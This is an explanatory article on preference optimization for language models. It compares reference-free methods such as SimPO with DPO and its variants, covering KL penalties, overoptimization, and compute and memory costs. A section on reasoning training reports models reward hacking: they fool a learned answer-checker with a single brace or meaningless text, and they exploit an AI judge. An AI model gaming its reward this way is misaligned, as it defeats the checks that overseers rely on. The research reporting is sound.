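| 2.8B | $10^{-6}$ | stable | overoptimized |
| 2.8B | $10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-8}$ | not tested | overoptimized |
| 6.9B | $10^{-6}$ | stable | overoptimized |
| 6.9B | $10^{-7}$ | not tested | stable |

No strength of the entropy bonus made the 2.8-billion-parameter model better than the SFT model it started from, even at a twentieth of the learning rate that worked with the KL penalty. The 1-billion-parameter model improved at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, but it improved about as much without the bonus. The low learning rate kept that run stable, and the bonus had no visible effect.

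### Why the bonus does not pull the model back

Çağatan and Akgün's explanation is that a KL penalty grows as the model drifts from the reference, whereas an entropy bonus doesn't pull it back towards any starting point. Suppose the model begins by writing 50-token summaries with an average log-probability of −1 nat per token under both it and the reference model. The KL penalty is zero, and an entropy bonus with $\beta=0.1$ is worth 0.1. Later, the model has drifted into odd text that averages −4 nats per token under the trained model and −8 under the reference. The KL penalty on that summary is now 10, enough to cancel almost any score the reward model could give, while the entropy bonus has increased from 0.1 to 0.4.

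The measurements are consistent with this account. The KL divergence between successive updates kept increasing in the entropy runs but stayed bounded in the runs with a KL penalty. The bonus shrank during stable runs and grew during overoptimized ones. Total drift was a less reliable sign of overoptimization, because a divergence that did little harm to the 1B model coincided with severe overoptimization in the 2.8B model.

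Large individual updates probably did not cause the drift and overoptimization. RLOO, as Çağatan and Akgün ran it, clips each update, so moving a token's probability beyond a set ratio does not improve the training objective. When they tightened the clipping range on the 2.8B model from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001, its drift still accelerated and it still overoptimized.

They also flipped the sign of the entropy term, so that training rewarded *likely* text. At 1B and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where every run with the bonus had failed, this prevented overoptimization, and the best setting came close to the KL-penalized model. The bonus itself therefore seems harmful at that size. At 2.8B, the flipped sign didn't help. Weak versions stalled and strong ones overoptimized, the reverse of the pattern at 1B. Since the larger model failed with either sign, the missing KL penalty explains its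 failure better than the entropy bonus does.

The flipped term adds average log-probability to the reward, as SimPO does offline, and could in principle reward a model for padding its answers with repetition. The 53-token limit on summaries left little room for padding, so the 1B result may not extend to long answers.

Each configuration ran with a single random seed. Oddly, the middle-sized model did worst, and Çağatan and Akgün say they can't fully rule out chance. The gap between the KL and entropy runs at $10^{-6}$ is less likely to be chance, because it appeared at all three sizes. The evidence covers only one task and one old family of models. Çağatan and Akgün could not extend the study to a dialogue dataset because even DPO failed to beat SFT there.

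Offline training can also overoptimize. When the researchers trained Pythia 1B with SimPO on fixed TL;DR pairs at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which suits DPO, it overoptimized at every target margin from 0 to 2, and more so at larger margins. Training worked well at $2\times10^{-7}$. The researchers suggest that fixed data and a fixed margin partly make up for the missing reference model offline, but a low learning rate seems to help a good deal too.

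### Repeated rounds of preference training

Between the two extremes, developers can train on a set of preference pairs, use the updated model to write responses for the next set, and repeat. *CycleResearcher* (2024) used SimPO this way to save compute. Two other projects give some idea of how much models degrade.

*SelfCite* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to cite the sentences that support its answers. The model proposed several citations for each statement. A citation earned a higher reward if removing the cited sentences made the model less likely to generate the statement, and if keeping only those sentences left the statement likely. *SelfCite* then used SimPO to train the model on pairs of better and worse citations. Citation quality kept improving over three rounds, each with 2,000 new examples, though most of the gain came in the first.

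A single long round of training worked less well. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, the citation score (F1, which combines precision and recall) rose from 64.1 before training to 71.5 with 2,000 examples. With 8,000, it fell back to 64.4 and the average citation length nearly doubled. The paper attributes the drop to the lack of a reference model and to training data that the model, as it changed, would no longer write. It has no DPO run to support the first explanation. Citation length may also have contributed, since leaving out a correction for it lowered the score to 60.5 even with only 2,000 examples.

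Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, compared repeated training with and without a reference model. They built on SPIN, a method that treats the dataset's response as chosen and the model's own response as rejected, with the previous round's model as the reference. Their method, T-SPIN, has no reference model. It adds a second comparison, which ranks the latest model's response $y'$ above one from the initial model, $y_0$:

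$$-\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}\right)-\beta\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)}\right)$$

They trained Zephyr 7B, a chat model, on 50,000 dataset responses. Before training, it averaged 38.56% on ten tests, including GSM8K and MMLU.

| Round | SPIN, with reference (%) | T-SPIN, no reference (%) | T-SPIN without the initial model's responses (%) |
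|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 39.75 |
| 2 | 39.84 | 42.56 | 39.45 |
| 3 | 41.14 | 42.79 | 41.63 |
| 4 | 40.92 | 43.23 | 41.64 |
| 5 | 40.62 | 43.47 | 41.79 |

After five rounds, the MMLU score had fallen from 56.9% to 53.6% with SPIN but had risen to 57.7% with T-SPIN. Adding a reference model back to T-SPIN lowered its average score in every round. Most of T-SPIN's overall gain came from GSM8K and an instruction-following test.

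In T-SPIN, the initial model's responses made training steadier, even though the loss pushes the trained model away from them. Without them, the GSM8K score dropped from 36.2% to 29.9% in the second round before recovering. Unlike the Pythia experiments, T-SPIN had no reward model to exploit. In its main comparison, the dataset's response is always the preferred one. A second comparison, with a tenth of the weight, prefers the latest model's response to the initial model's. T-SPIN therefore shows that a model can train on its own samples for several rounds without a reference model, at least when responses from a fixed dataset remain the main target.

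SPIN also updated its reference model each round, so the reference limited how far the model could move in one round but not in total. Iterative DPO often works the same way. A moving reference restrains drift much less than the frozen copy in ordinary DPO. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that if noisy preferences distort the model in one round, the next round uses that distorted model as its reference, and the errors can build up.

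### Why reasoning training often drops the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model typically writes a group of solutions to each problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. *DAPO* (2025), an influential open recipe of this kind, leaves out the KL penalty. It argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning *should* end up far from where it started. It uses a rule-based reward of 1 for a final answer equivalent to the known one and −1 otherwise.

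A KL penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which a learned reward is accurate. This reason for a reference model doesn't apply when a rule compares final answers, because the comparison stays accurate however unusual the preceding text is. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) shows the difference in mathematics training. When a small model trained to check answers supplied the reward, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's judgments after about 450 iterations. The model being trained had learned to fool the checker with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of meaningless text. A rule-based checker remained stable.

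Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They note that the KL penalty slows training and that several recent recipes have dropped it when using rule-based rewards, but they warn against dropping it with reward models or AI judges. In one of their runs, a model learned to exploit a judge even though the judge had access to the correct answer.

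Small ablations support dropping the penalty when rewards are reliable. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) removed it for Qwen3 1.7B and found only small differences in reasoning scores, and *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) found that removing it had no noticeable effect on training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a collapse after removing a KL penalty in a task that gave a reward only at the end. But that penalty compared the model with the version that had just generated the data, so the result is about the size of each update, not the distance from a starting point.

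### When a KL penalty is not enough

A checkable reward doesn't prevent every kind of overoptimization. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B with DAPO. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition problems peaked at 37.1% after 140 steps and then declined, while its reward on the training problems kept rising. The model seemed to settle on habits that solved the training problems but did not generalize.

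When training resumed from the best checkpoint with a KL penalty towards that checkpoint, strengths of 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline. A strength of 1 prevented the decline, but accuracy also stopped improving. A penalty towards the original base model made performance deteriorate rapidly, though the paper mentions this only in a footnote and gives no figures.

Part of the problem is that the KL penalty only weakly discourages a model from abandoning solutions the reference model would have given. In the experiments, stronger penalties sharply reduced the divergence they targeted but had much less effect on the divergence in the opposite direction, which is more sensitive to abandoned solutions.

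ARMOR instead uses the reference model as a source of examples. Each group of 16 solutions includes one correct solution from the best earlier checkpoint. This alone stopped the decline. To raise accuracy further, Huang and colleagues also changed the objective to train a mixture of the current model and the reference. After 200 more steps, accuracy reached 43.0%. They chose checkpoints by accuracy on this same test, which inflates the figure, but accuracy on the 2025 problems also rose, from 15.2% to 18.1%. Generating the extra solutions increases the computation needed for sampling by about 25%.

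Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found a related effect within a single set of training problems. As a model improves, the problems it can learn from change, and it forgets how to solve earlier ones. To isolate this effect, they collected successful solutions from reinforcement learning without a KL penalty and used them for SFT, once in their original order and once shuffled. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learning to program, success rates ended 12.4 points below each problem's best earlier level with the original order and 4.3 points below with the shuffled one. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty limited the gains and did not reliably prevent forgetting. Mixing old successful solutions into training worked better.

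A KL penalty may still help protect skills that the current reward doesn't test. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models for chat, using a modified KL penalty to try to preserve their mathematical ability. Their mathematics performance declined when the penalty was weak, but a strong penalty limited the gains from chat training.

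## What else can keep the model close to its starting point?

The simplest substitute for a reference model is a short training run at a low learning rate. On Llama 3 8B, halving SimPO's learning rate seems to have preserved more mathematical ability than adding a supervised term did, and it gave a slightly better chat score. Changing the reward and selecting tokens have also improved chat scores, but there is little evidence about how they affect other skills. Methods that bring back part of the reference signal lose the memory saving, and one of them pushes the model harder than DPO does.

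### Short training at a low learning rate

Meng and colleagues attribute SimPO's low drift partly to a small learning rate and varied data. Their SimPO runs used learning rates from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ and made one pass over the data in batches of 128 pairs. For the roughly 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, that is about 480 steps.

Settings like these limit how far the weights can move. The Adam optimizer rescales gradients, so one step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, and the schedule in these runs averages about half the peak rate. At a peak of $10^{-6}$, a weight can therefore move by only about 0.00024 in the whole run, however far the loss is from its minimum. But the model's output can change a lot even when the weights move little.

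Only the learning rate has been tested cleanly. In the earlier comparison on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a rate of $10^{-6}$ lowered GSM8K by about 20 points more than $5\times10^{-7}$ did. Reducing the rate further to $4\times10^{-7}$ gave a GSM8K score of 77.9% instead of 77.0%, a difference within the noise, while the AlpacaEval 2 score dropped from 44.6% to 38.8%. On Gemma 2 9B, rates of $6\times10^{-7}$, $8\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ gave GSM8K scores between 87.4% and 88.3% and chat scores between 71.0% and 72.4%, so the lower rates did no harm but weren't needed to protect GSM8K. A safe rate for one model may be too high for another, and the only way to find out is to test the trained model on skills outside the preference data.

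The evidence on the length of training is less direct. Meng and colleagues tried one to three passes over the data in preliminary experiments and found that one generally worked best for every method. In Li and colleagues' SimPO runs from an SFT model, tripling the training budget cut the win rate from 63% to 34%. Gupta and colleagues found that KL divergence kept growing during SimPO training before it levelled off, without a matching improvement in chat scores. They recommend stopping early, which requires a developer to evaluate several checkpoints.

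Meng and colleagues did not vary data diversity separately from other factors. Diverse data alone can't prevent collapse, since Llama-2 also collapsed on UltraFeedback when trained with Li and colleagues' per-token loss.

### A supervised term on the chosen response

A supervised term penalizes the model for making chosen responses less likely, but it doesn't refer to the starting model. If $p_w$ is the distribution that the chosen responses come from, the average supervised loss is

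$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\mathcal{H}(p_w)+\mathrm{KL}\left(p_w\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right)$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}(p_w)$ is fixed, so training can lower this loss only by moving the model towards the chosen responses. If the starting model gives a chosen response a log-probability of −80, raising it to −60 lowers the loss, even though this moves the model away from its starting point.

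How well a pull towards the chosen responses keeps the model near its starting point depends on which model generated them. In Meng and colleagues' Instruct setups, the chosen response was the best of five from the starting model. If the five were ordinary samples, picking the best would put the distribution of chosen responses, $p_w$, at most about 0.8 nats from the starting model, so a pull towards the chosen responses is nearly a pull towards the start. In the Base setups, other models generated the responses, so a pull towards the chosen ones can differ widely from a pull towards the start.

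The earlier GSM8K results fit this account. ORPO and CPO stayed within about 4 points of the starting model in the Instruct setups and scored higher than it in the Base setups. A supervised term can apparently improve a skill as well as preserve it, but it could also weaken mathematical skill if the dataset's mathematics is poor.

The term gives the chosen response strong protection. Let $w$ be the weight that fades as a pair becomes well separated, and $g_w$ and $g_l$ the gradients of the two log-probabilities, as before. A small step on CPO's loss, with step size $\eta$, changes the chosen response's log-probability by approximately

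$$\eta\left[(1+\beta w)\|g_w\|^2-\beta w\,\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\right]$$

With $\beta=0.1$, CPO makes the chosen response less likely only if the inner product is at least 11 times $\|g_w\|^2$. In the earlier example, where $\|g_w\|^2$ was 4 and the inner product was 5, DPO lowered the chosen response's log-probability, but CPO would raise it.

On the earlier example pair with $\lambda=0.1$, ORPO pushes the chosen response's average log-probability up about 16 times as hard as it pushes the rejected response's down. This helps explain why ORPO and CPO preserve skills but learn less from the preferences.

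Meng and colleagues added a supervised term to SimPO in their second Llama-3-Instruct experiment, the one with better-ranked pairs:

| Method | Supervised term | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 26.0 | 68.7 |
| SimPO | no | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| DPO | no | 48.2 | 54.5 |
| SimPO with supervised term | yes | 41.4 | 64.1 |
| ORPO | yes | 38.1 | 66.7 |
| RRHF | yes | 37.9 | 58.7 |
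| CPO | yes | 34.1 | 67.8 |

The term reversed about two thirds of SimPO's drop in mathematics, but it lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12.3 points, nearly half of what SimPO had gained. RRHF again got worse at mathematics, this time by 10 points, despite its supervised term.

Lowering the learning rate looks like a better trade-off than adding the supervised term. At $5\times10^{-7}$, SimPO scored 44.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and lost only 1.5 points on GSM8K. The comparison is imperfect because that GSM8K test had no worked examples in its prompts, while the one in the table had five. Meng and colleagues also report only one result for the supervised term, so giving it a smaller weight might have worked better.

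An experiment with DPO suggests that a small weight needn't hurt chat scores. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) added the term to DPO on Llama 3 8B after SFT and tried weights from 0.01 to 0.5. At the upper end, the term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. A weight of 0.03 gave the best chat score, raising length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3% to 26.1%. They give no GSM8K score for this variant, and a term that weak may not protect much.

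Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that ORPO's separate supervised term is partly redundant. If $P_w$ and $P_l$ are the typical token probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, ORPO's comparison expands to

$$-\log P_w-\log(1-P_l)+\log\left[P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)\right]$$

ORPO's loss combines a supervised loss per token with a comparison between preferred and rejected responses. In one study, a separate SFT stage followed by training on the comparison alone produced better chat models than ORPO's original single stage.

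But the last part of the expansion largely cancels the first part's seeming protection. Suppose $P_w$ falls from 0.45 to 0.05 while $P_l$ stays at a twentieth of $P_w$. The supervised part rises from 0.8 to 3.0, but the whole comparison only rises from 0.03 to 0.05. So without its explicit supervised term, ORPO does little to stop both responses from becoming less likely. An earlier SFT stage improves the model's starting point but can't keep the model close to it.

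### Changing the shape of the reward

AlphaPO keeps SimPO's average log-probability but bends the reward. With $P$ again as the typical token probability of a response, its reward is

$$r_\alpha(x,y)=\beta\,\frac{1-P^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this becomes SimPO's reward, $\beta\log P$. When $\alpha$ is positive, the reward changes faster for unlikely responses. If the model ranks a pair in the wrong order, the chosen response is the less likely one, so AlphaPO puts more weight on raising its probability. Once the order is right, AlphaPO puts more weight on lowering the rejected response's probability, but the reward gap also grows faster, so the pair loses its influence on training sooner.

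In the earlier example with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the chosen response's average log-probability stayed at −0.8, and SimPO reached a loss of 0.007 when the rejected response's average had fallen to −3.8. With $\alpha=0.25$, AlphaPO reaches the same loss when the rejected response's average is about −2.7, so the required gap shrinks from 3.0 to 1.9 nats per token.

This restraint applies to the gap, not to the chosen response itself. If the chosen response's average falls to −3.0, AlphaPO needs a gap of only 1.2 nats for the same loss, so low probabilities make its target easier to reach. Gupta and colleagues prove that, for practically every useful value of $\alpha$, the reward is steeper at lower probabilities, which pushes training toward making both responses less likely.

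When Gupta and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from −2 to 2 on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the likelihoods shifted most when $\alpha$ was near zero, as in SimPO, and less at either extreme. But the best chat scores came from small positive values (0.25 for Mistral and Llama 3, 0.1 for Gemma), not from the values that restrained training most.

| Model | Ranking model | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) | AlphaPO (%) |
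|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | PairRM | 22.0 | 29.7 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | PairRM | 39.2 | 42.1 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | ArmoRM | 47.2 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | ArmoRM | 67.8 | 73.7 | 74.1 |

These are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores. On Arena-Hard, AlphaPO did slightly worse than SimPO with Gemma. AlphaPO's KL divergence was about the same as SimPO's, so it improved the results of the model's drift without reducing the drift. Its HellaSwag and TruthfulQA scores were up to 1.2 points higher than SimPO's, but Gupta and colleagues don't report scores on GSM8K or MMLU, where the 2024 models lost most.

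Like SimPO, AlphaPO saves memory by not needing a second model, but it adds one more setting to tune. Gupta and colleagues tuned AlphaPO starting from SimPO's best settings, which may have given it a small advantage in the comparison.

### Training on fewer tokens

ConfPO, a variant of SimPO, keeps the form of the reward but trains only on tokens with a below-average probability. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, the model writes the number 22 as two tokens. The first digit may be uncertain and count towards the reward, while the second is a predictable continuation and is excluded.

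The choice is based on the size of the gradients. Raising a token's logit by a small amount raises its log-probability by $1-p$ times that amount, where $p$ is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.8 for a token with a probability of 20% and 0.05 for one with a probability of 95%. Yoon and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between a token's probability and the size of its gradient throughout training.

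When trained on only the likely tokens, the model learned to rank the chosen responses higher on those tokens about as accurately as in the other runs, but its chat score barely improved or got worse. This suggests that some of the separation SimPO achieves between chosen and rejected responses has no effect on quality, which would explain why ConfPO reached better scores than SimPO at a similar KL divergence.

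ConfPO had a higher Arena-Hard win rate than SimPO, at 16.9% versus 13.8% for Mistral-Base and 23.8% versus 21.1% for Llama-3-Base. There was almost no benefit with Llama-3-Instruct, whose AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 48.8% to 49.1%. ConfPO's selection also works with a reference model. Applied to DPO, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 18.1% to 23.3% on Mistral-Base and from 25.4% to 29.4% on Llama-3-Base.

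ConfPO uses probabilities that training already computes, so it needs no extra model or pass. But it doesn't limit how far a selected token's probability can move. A rejected token that training makes less likely will usually stay below the average, so the loss can keep lowering its probability. Yoon and colleagues evaluated the models on two chat benchmarks, so it is unclear whether training on fewer tokens also preserves mathematical ability or knowledge.

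### Using the reference model on some pairs

HyPO, the method of Yuan and colleagues, keeps the reference model but ignores it whenever it prefers the rejected response. They object that DPO eases off too early on such pairs. With $\beta=1$, suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by 3 nats and the trained model still favours it by 1. DPO's weight has already dropped to 0.12, although the order is still wrong. HyPO replaces the reference log-ratio $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with zero whenever it is negative:

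$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\Delta-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ref}})\right]\right)$$

The weight on that pair is then 0.73. Such pairs are common. Even a model trained with SimPO gave the rejected response a higher total log-probability than the chosen one in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs.

Yuan and colleagues present HyPO as a way to get the benefits of both approaches, but it does not restrain the model more than either. This table repeats the earlier example with $\beta=0.1$ and shows how far the chosen response's lead must grow before a pair has almost no influence left:

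| Starting lead (nats) | No reference (nats) | DPO (nats) | HyPO (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| +30 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

HyPO drops the reference model where that model would have stopped training early and keeps it where the model makes training continue. It therefore always requires the larger of the changes needed with and without the reference model. The loss gives no reason to expect less drift than with DPO, and Yuan and colleagues don't report KL divergence.

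HyPO improved chat scores over DPO. In a controlled run on Llama 3 8B after SFT, its responses beat DPO's in 55.9% of comparisons, and its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score was 28.8% against DPO's 24.3%. SimPO scored 30.7%. HyPO scored higher than SimPO only when its reference model had been trained with SimPO, so the reference was no longer the model's starting point. That change raised HyPO's score to 33.2%, and adding a constant margin raised it to 34.7%.

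The GSM8K scores show no sign that HyPO protects mathematics better:

| Setup | Starting model (%) | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) | HyPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 34.6 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 31.8 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 44.1 | 41.6 | 39.8 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3-Base | 50.3 | 54.7 | 50.4 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 74.8 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 70.3 |

On average, HyPO lost 2.9 points, SimPO 1.8 and DPO 0.6. Many of these differences are within sampling error, but they don't support the paper's statement that HyPO maintains or improves performance on every task relative to the baselines. HyPO lost less on MMLU, an average of 0.3 points.

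All the losses here are much smaller than those reported in 2024. SimPO lost 3.5 points on Llama-3-Instruct, compared with 18 in Meng and colleagues' original test, and DPO lost 1.3, compared with 19. Yuan and colleagues don't discuss the gap. They used similar learning rates and some of the same released models, so differences in how the two groups ran the test may explain part of it.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* proposes N-DPO, which also keeps a reference model. In Li and colleagues' collapse test on Llama-2, N-DPO did worse than a supervised term alone. The test didn't involve ordinary chat training, but it gives no reason to prefer N-DPO as a safeguard against collapse.

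HyPO and N-DPO need the reference model's score for every training response, so they give up SimPO's memory saving unless developers compute and store the scores in advance. HyPO took barely longer than DPO in the controlled runs (7.2 hours against 7.1), but its best version first requires a complete SimPO run to produce the reference model.

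## How much compute and memory does dropping the reference model save?

In a single training run, dropping the reference model saves about a fifth of the time and a tenth of the memory. But developers can save the same memory with DPO by computing the reference model's scores in advance, and they can get most of the speedup by reusing those scores in later runs. SimPO also has an extra setting to tune. In the experiments that introduced SimPO, the wider search for settings probably used more compute than dropping the reference model saved.

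Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with a plain implementation of DPO on Llama 3 8B after SFT, using eight H100 GPUs. SimPO cut the run time by roughly 20% and the peak memory per GPU by about 10%. They acknowledged in a footnote that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if the program ran the reference model separately from training, but wrote that this was not standard practice in 2024.

### Where the time goes

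In a forward pass, a model computes the probability of each token in a text. For a model with $N$ parameters, this takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter, takes about $4N$, so a training step takes about $6N$ per token. Many programs save memory by discarding the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, and recomputing them during the backward pass. This adds about $2N$, for a total of about $8N$.

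The reference model is frozen, so DPO runs only a forward pass through it, which adds $2N$ to the compute. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) breaks down DPO's computation the same way, into a forward pass through each model and a backward pass through the policy only.

| Weights trained | Activations recomputed | Without reference model | With reference model | Saved by dropping it (%) |
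|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | no | $6N$ | $8N$ | 25 |
| All | yes | $8N$ | $10N$ | 20 |
| LoRA | no | $4N$ | $6N$ | 33 |
| LoRA | yes | $6N$ | $8N$ | 25 |

LoRA reduces the compute used in the backward pass, because training doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights. The reference pass takes as much compute as before, so it makes up a larger share of the total.

The measured 20% is consistent with the second row. The count leaves out communication between GPUs and the extra compute for attention on long texts, but attention adds compute to every pass, so omitting it has little effect on the shares.

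Dropping the reference model may save only a few minutes when training on 60,000 preference pairs. Suppose the pairs contain 60 million tokens, counting each prompt twice. Running an 8-billion-parameter reference model over them takes about $10^{18}$ operations. Eight H100s working at 40% of their peak speed would finish in about five minutes, and the whole DPO run would take about 25 minutes.

### Where the memory goes

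A common form of mixed-precision training with the Adam optimizer needs about 16 bytes for each trained parameter. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each, a more precise copy of the weight takes 4, and Adam's two running averages take 4 each. The reference model is frozen, so it needs only a 2-byte weight per parameter, which is 2 of the 18 bytes in total, or 11%. For Llama 3 8B, that is 16 GB out of 144 GB, or 2 GB out of 18 GB on each of eight GPUs that split both models evenly.

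Activations and logits add to the total. Llama 3 produces about 128,000 logits at every position, so the logits for one pair of 2,048-token sequences take 2.1 GB at 4 bytes each, slightly more than a GPU's share of the reference weights. NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* warns that standard DPO builds the full table of logits for both models and can run out of memory on long texts. NVIDIA instead calculates the logits for 256 tokens at a time and discards them before moving on, which leaves the loss practically unchanged.

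With activations and logits included, the reference weights should take up less than 11% of the memory. The close match with the measured 10% may therefore be partly a coincidence, since that figure also depends on how the program divides the models among the GPUs and when it runs each pass. The reference model's share of memory also depends on numerical precision. TRL, a widely used training library, loads a model at 4 bytes per parameter if the user gives only its name, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page. A reference model at that precision would take up about 20% of the memory before activations.

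*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the saving for a 70-billion-parameter model at about 140 GB, or 2 bytes per parameter. It adds that removing the reference model doubles the available GPU memory. Memory could double only if the two models had almost filled the GPUs. In the Llama example, on 80 GB GPUs, free memory before activations would grow from 62 GB to 64 GB.

### Computing the scores in advance

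In ordinary DPO, the reference model's scores never change, so a developer can run the model over the dataset once, store the scores and remove the model from memory. DPO needs two reference log-probabilities per pair. At 4 bytes each, those for 60,000 pairs occupy 480 KB, whereas the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take 16 GB.

One public example is camilablank's *Reference logprobs cache (DPO)*, which contains the scores that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave to 259,922 pairs. At 8 bytes per pair, the scores take up about 2.1 MB.

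For a single pass over the data, storing the scores saves memory but no arithmetic, because the reference model has to read every response once in either case. The saving in arithmetic comes from using the scores again. Neither $\beta$ nor the learning rate affects them, so a developer who is searching for good values of both can use one file for every run. This table assumes that the program trains all the weights and recomputes activations:

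| Passes over the data, in one run or several | Reference cost per token and pass | Further saving from dropping the reference model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2N$ | 20 |
| 3 | $0.67N$ | 8 |
| 10 | $0.2N$ | 2 |

After ten one-pass runs on the same data, then, the reference model has added only about 2% to the cost of DPO.

Libraries now make it easy to compute the reference scores before training. The nonprofit institute Ai2 trained its Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 chat models with DPO, and its *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* page describes a training program that stores the scores and then removes the reference model from memory. The only visible effect is a wait before the first training losses appear. The program also uses length-normalized DPO by default, so developers can combine SimPO's treatment of length with a reference model without keeping a second model in memory. *Precision-Aware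 Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also computed all reference scores before the first update.

TRL's option to precompute the reference model's log probabilities, `precompute_ref_log_probs`, is off by default. It doesn't work with Liger Kernel, an add-on that Hugging Face says cuts memory use by 60%. If a run saves close to that much, a TRL user short of memory would do better to keep the reference model loaded and turn on Liger Kernel.

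### When stored scores do not work

A response the model has just written has no stored score, so online training with a KL penalty needs the reference model to be available. Training in rounds is easier, because the developer can score each new set of pairs with the reference model before the round begins.

Stored scores also become useless if the reference model changes during a run, because precomputation "fixes the reference policy for the run" (*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, 2026). Hugging Face's TRL library has an option to update the reference model during training. By default, it replaces the reference every 512 steps with a mixture of 60% current model and 40% old reference. This option can't be combined with precomputed scores. TRL also can't precompute scores for a streamed dataset.

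A change in how the program prepares the text is more dangerous, because training may continue with wrong reference scores. Suppose a developer lowers the maximum length, which cuts the last 400 tokens off a long chosen response. If those tokens averaged −1 nat each, the stored reference score still includes them and is 400 nats too low. At $\beta=0.1$, the pair's margin is then 40 too high, and the pair has almost no influence on training. If the same thing happens to a rejected response, the margin is 40 too low, and the pair keeps nearly its full weight even if training raises the margin a long way.

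Ai2's program guards against this by naming each file after a fingerprint of the settings that produced it. According to camilablank, the program ignores the file if the tokenizer, dataset, maximum length, model or type of loss differs. Fireworks AI, which sells model training and hosting, similarly advises customers to keep the model, tokenizer and text formatting consistent with the stored scores, and to recompute the scores if the base model changes.

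### Why adapters need no second copy

With LoRA, switching off the adapter (the small added matrices) restores the model as it was before preference training, so one copy of the weights can serve as both the trained model and the reference model.

Without this sharing, the reference model would take a much larger share of memory than in full training. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 64 adds about 3% as many parameters. At 16 bytes each, these need half a byte per original parameter, on top of the 2 bytes for the frozen weight. A separate reference model would add another 2 bytes, or 44% of the total excluding activations.

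Libraries normally avoid that copy. According to Axolotl's *RLHF (Beta)* page, Axolotl doesn't load a separate reference model for adapter training unless the user asks for one. On Fireworks AI, LoRA training with DPO normally shares the frozen weights, while training all the weights uses a separate process for the reference model. ORPO needs no reference process.

Sharing becomes harder if the developer also used an adapter for SFT. Switching that adapter off gives the pretrained model rather than the SFT model that preference training started from. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* suggests merging the SFT adapter into the weights and training a new adapter on top. The developer can also load the SFT adapter twice, which duplicates only the small matrices.

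Sharing the weights doesn't save time, because the program still has to run them once with the adapter and once without. So dropping the reference model would cut the arithmetic in a LoRA run by 25% to 33%, unless the developer reuses stored scores.

### Larger savings in the same training step

Other changes to DPO can save as much memory as dropping the reference model. In *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B with LoRA on eight accelerators, keeping the reference model throughout. They first changed the program to calculate logits only for the response tokens that the loss uses, not for prompts or padding. This cut peak memory by 38%, from 23.6 GB to 14.7 GB, without changing the rewards. Their baseline was a faster variant that processed both responses together and needed more memory than the original program. Compared with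 the original, the saving was about 21%.

They also tried running the backward pass for only one response in each pair, chosen at random, and doubling its gradient so that the average update was still correct. This saves $2N$ out of $8N$ by the count above, the same as dropping the reference model. In practice, it cut training time from 188 to 128 minutes (32%). Average accuracy on seven tests, including GSM8K, fell from 58.3% to 58.1%. It also fell by 0.45 points in a repeat with another random seed and by 0.31 points in a run on Mistral 7B.

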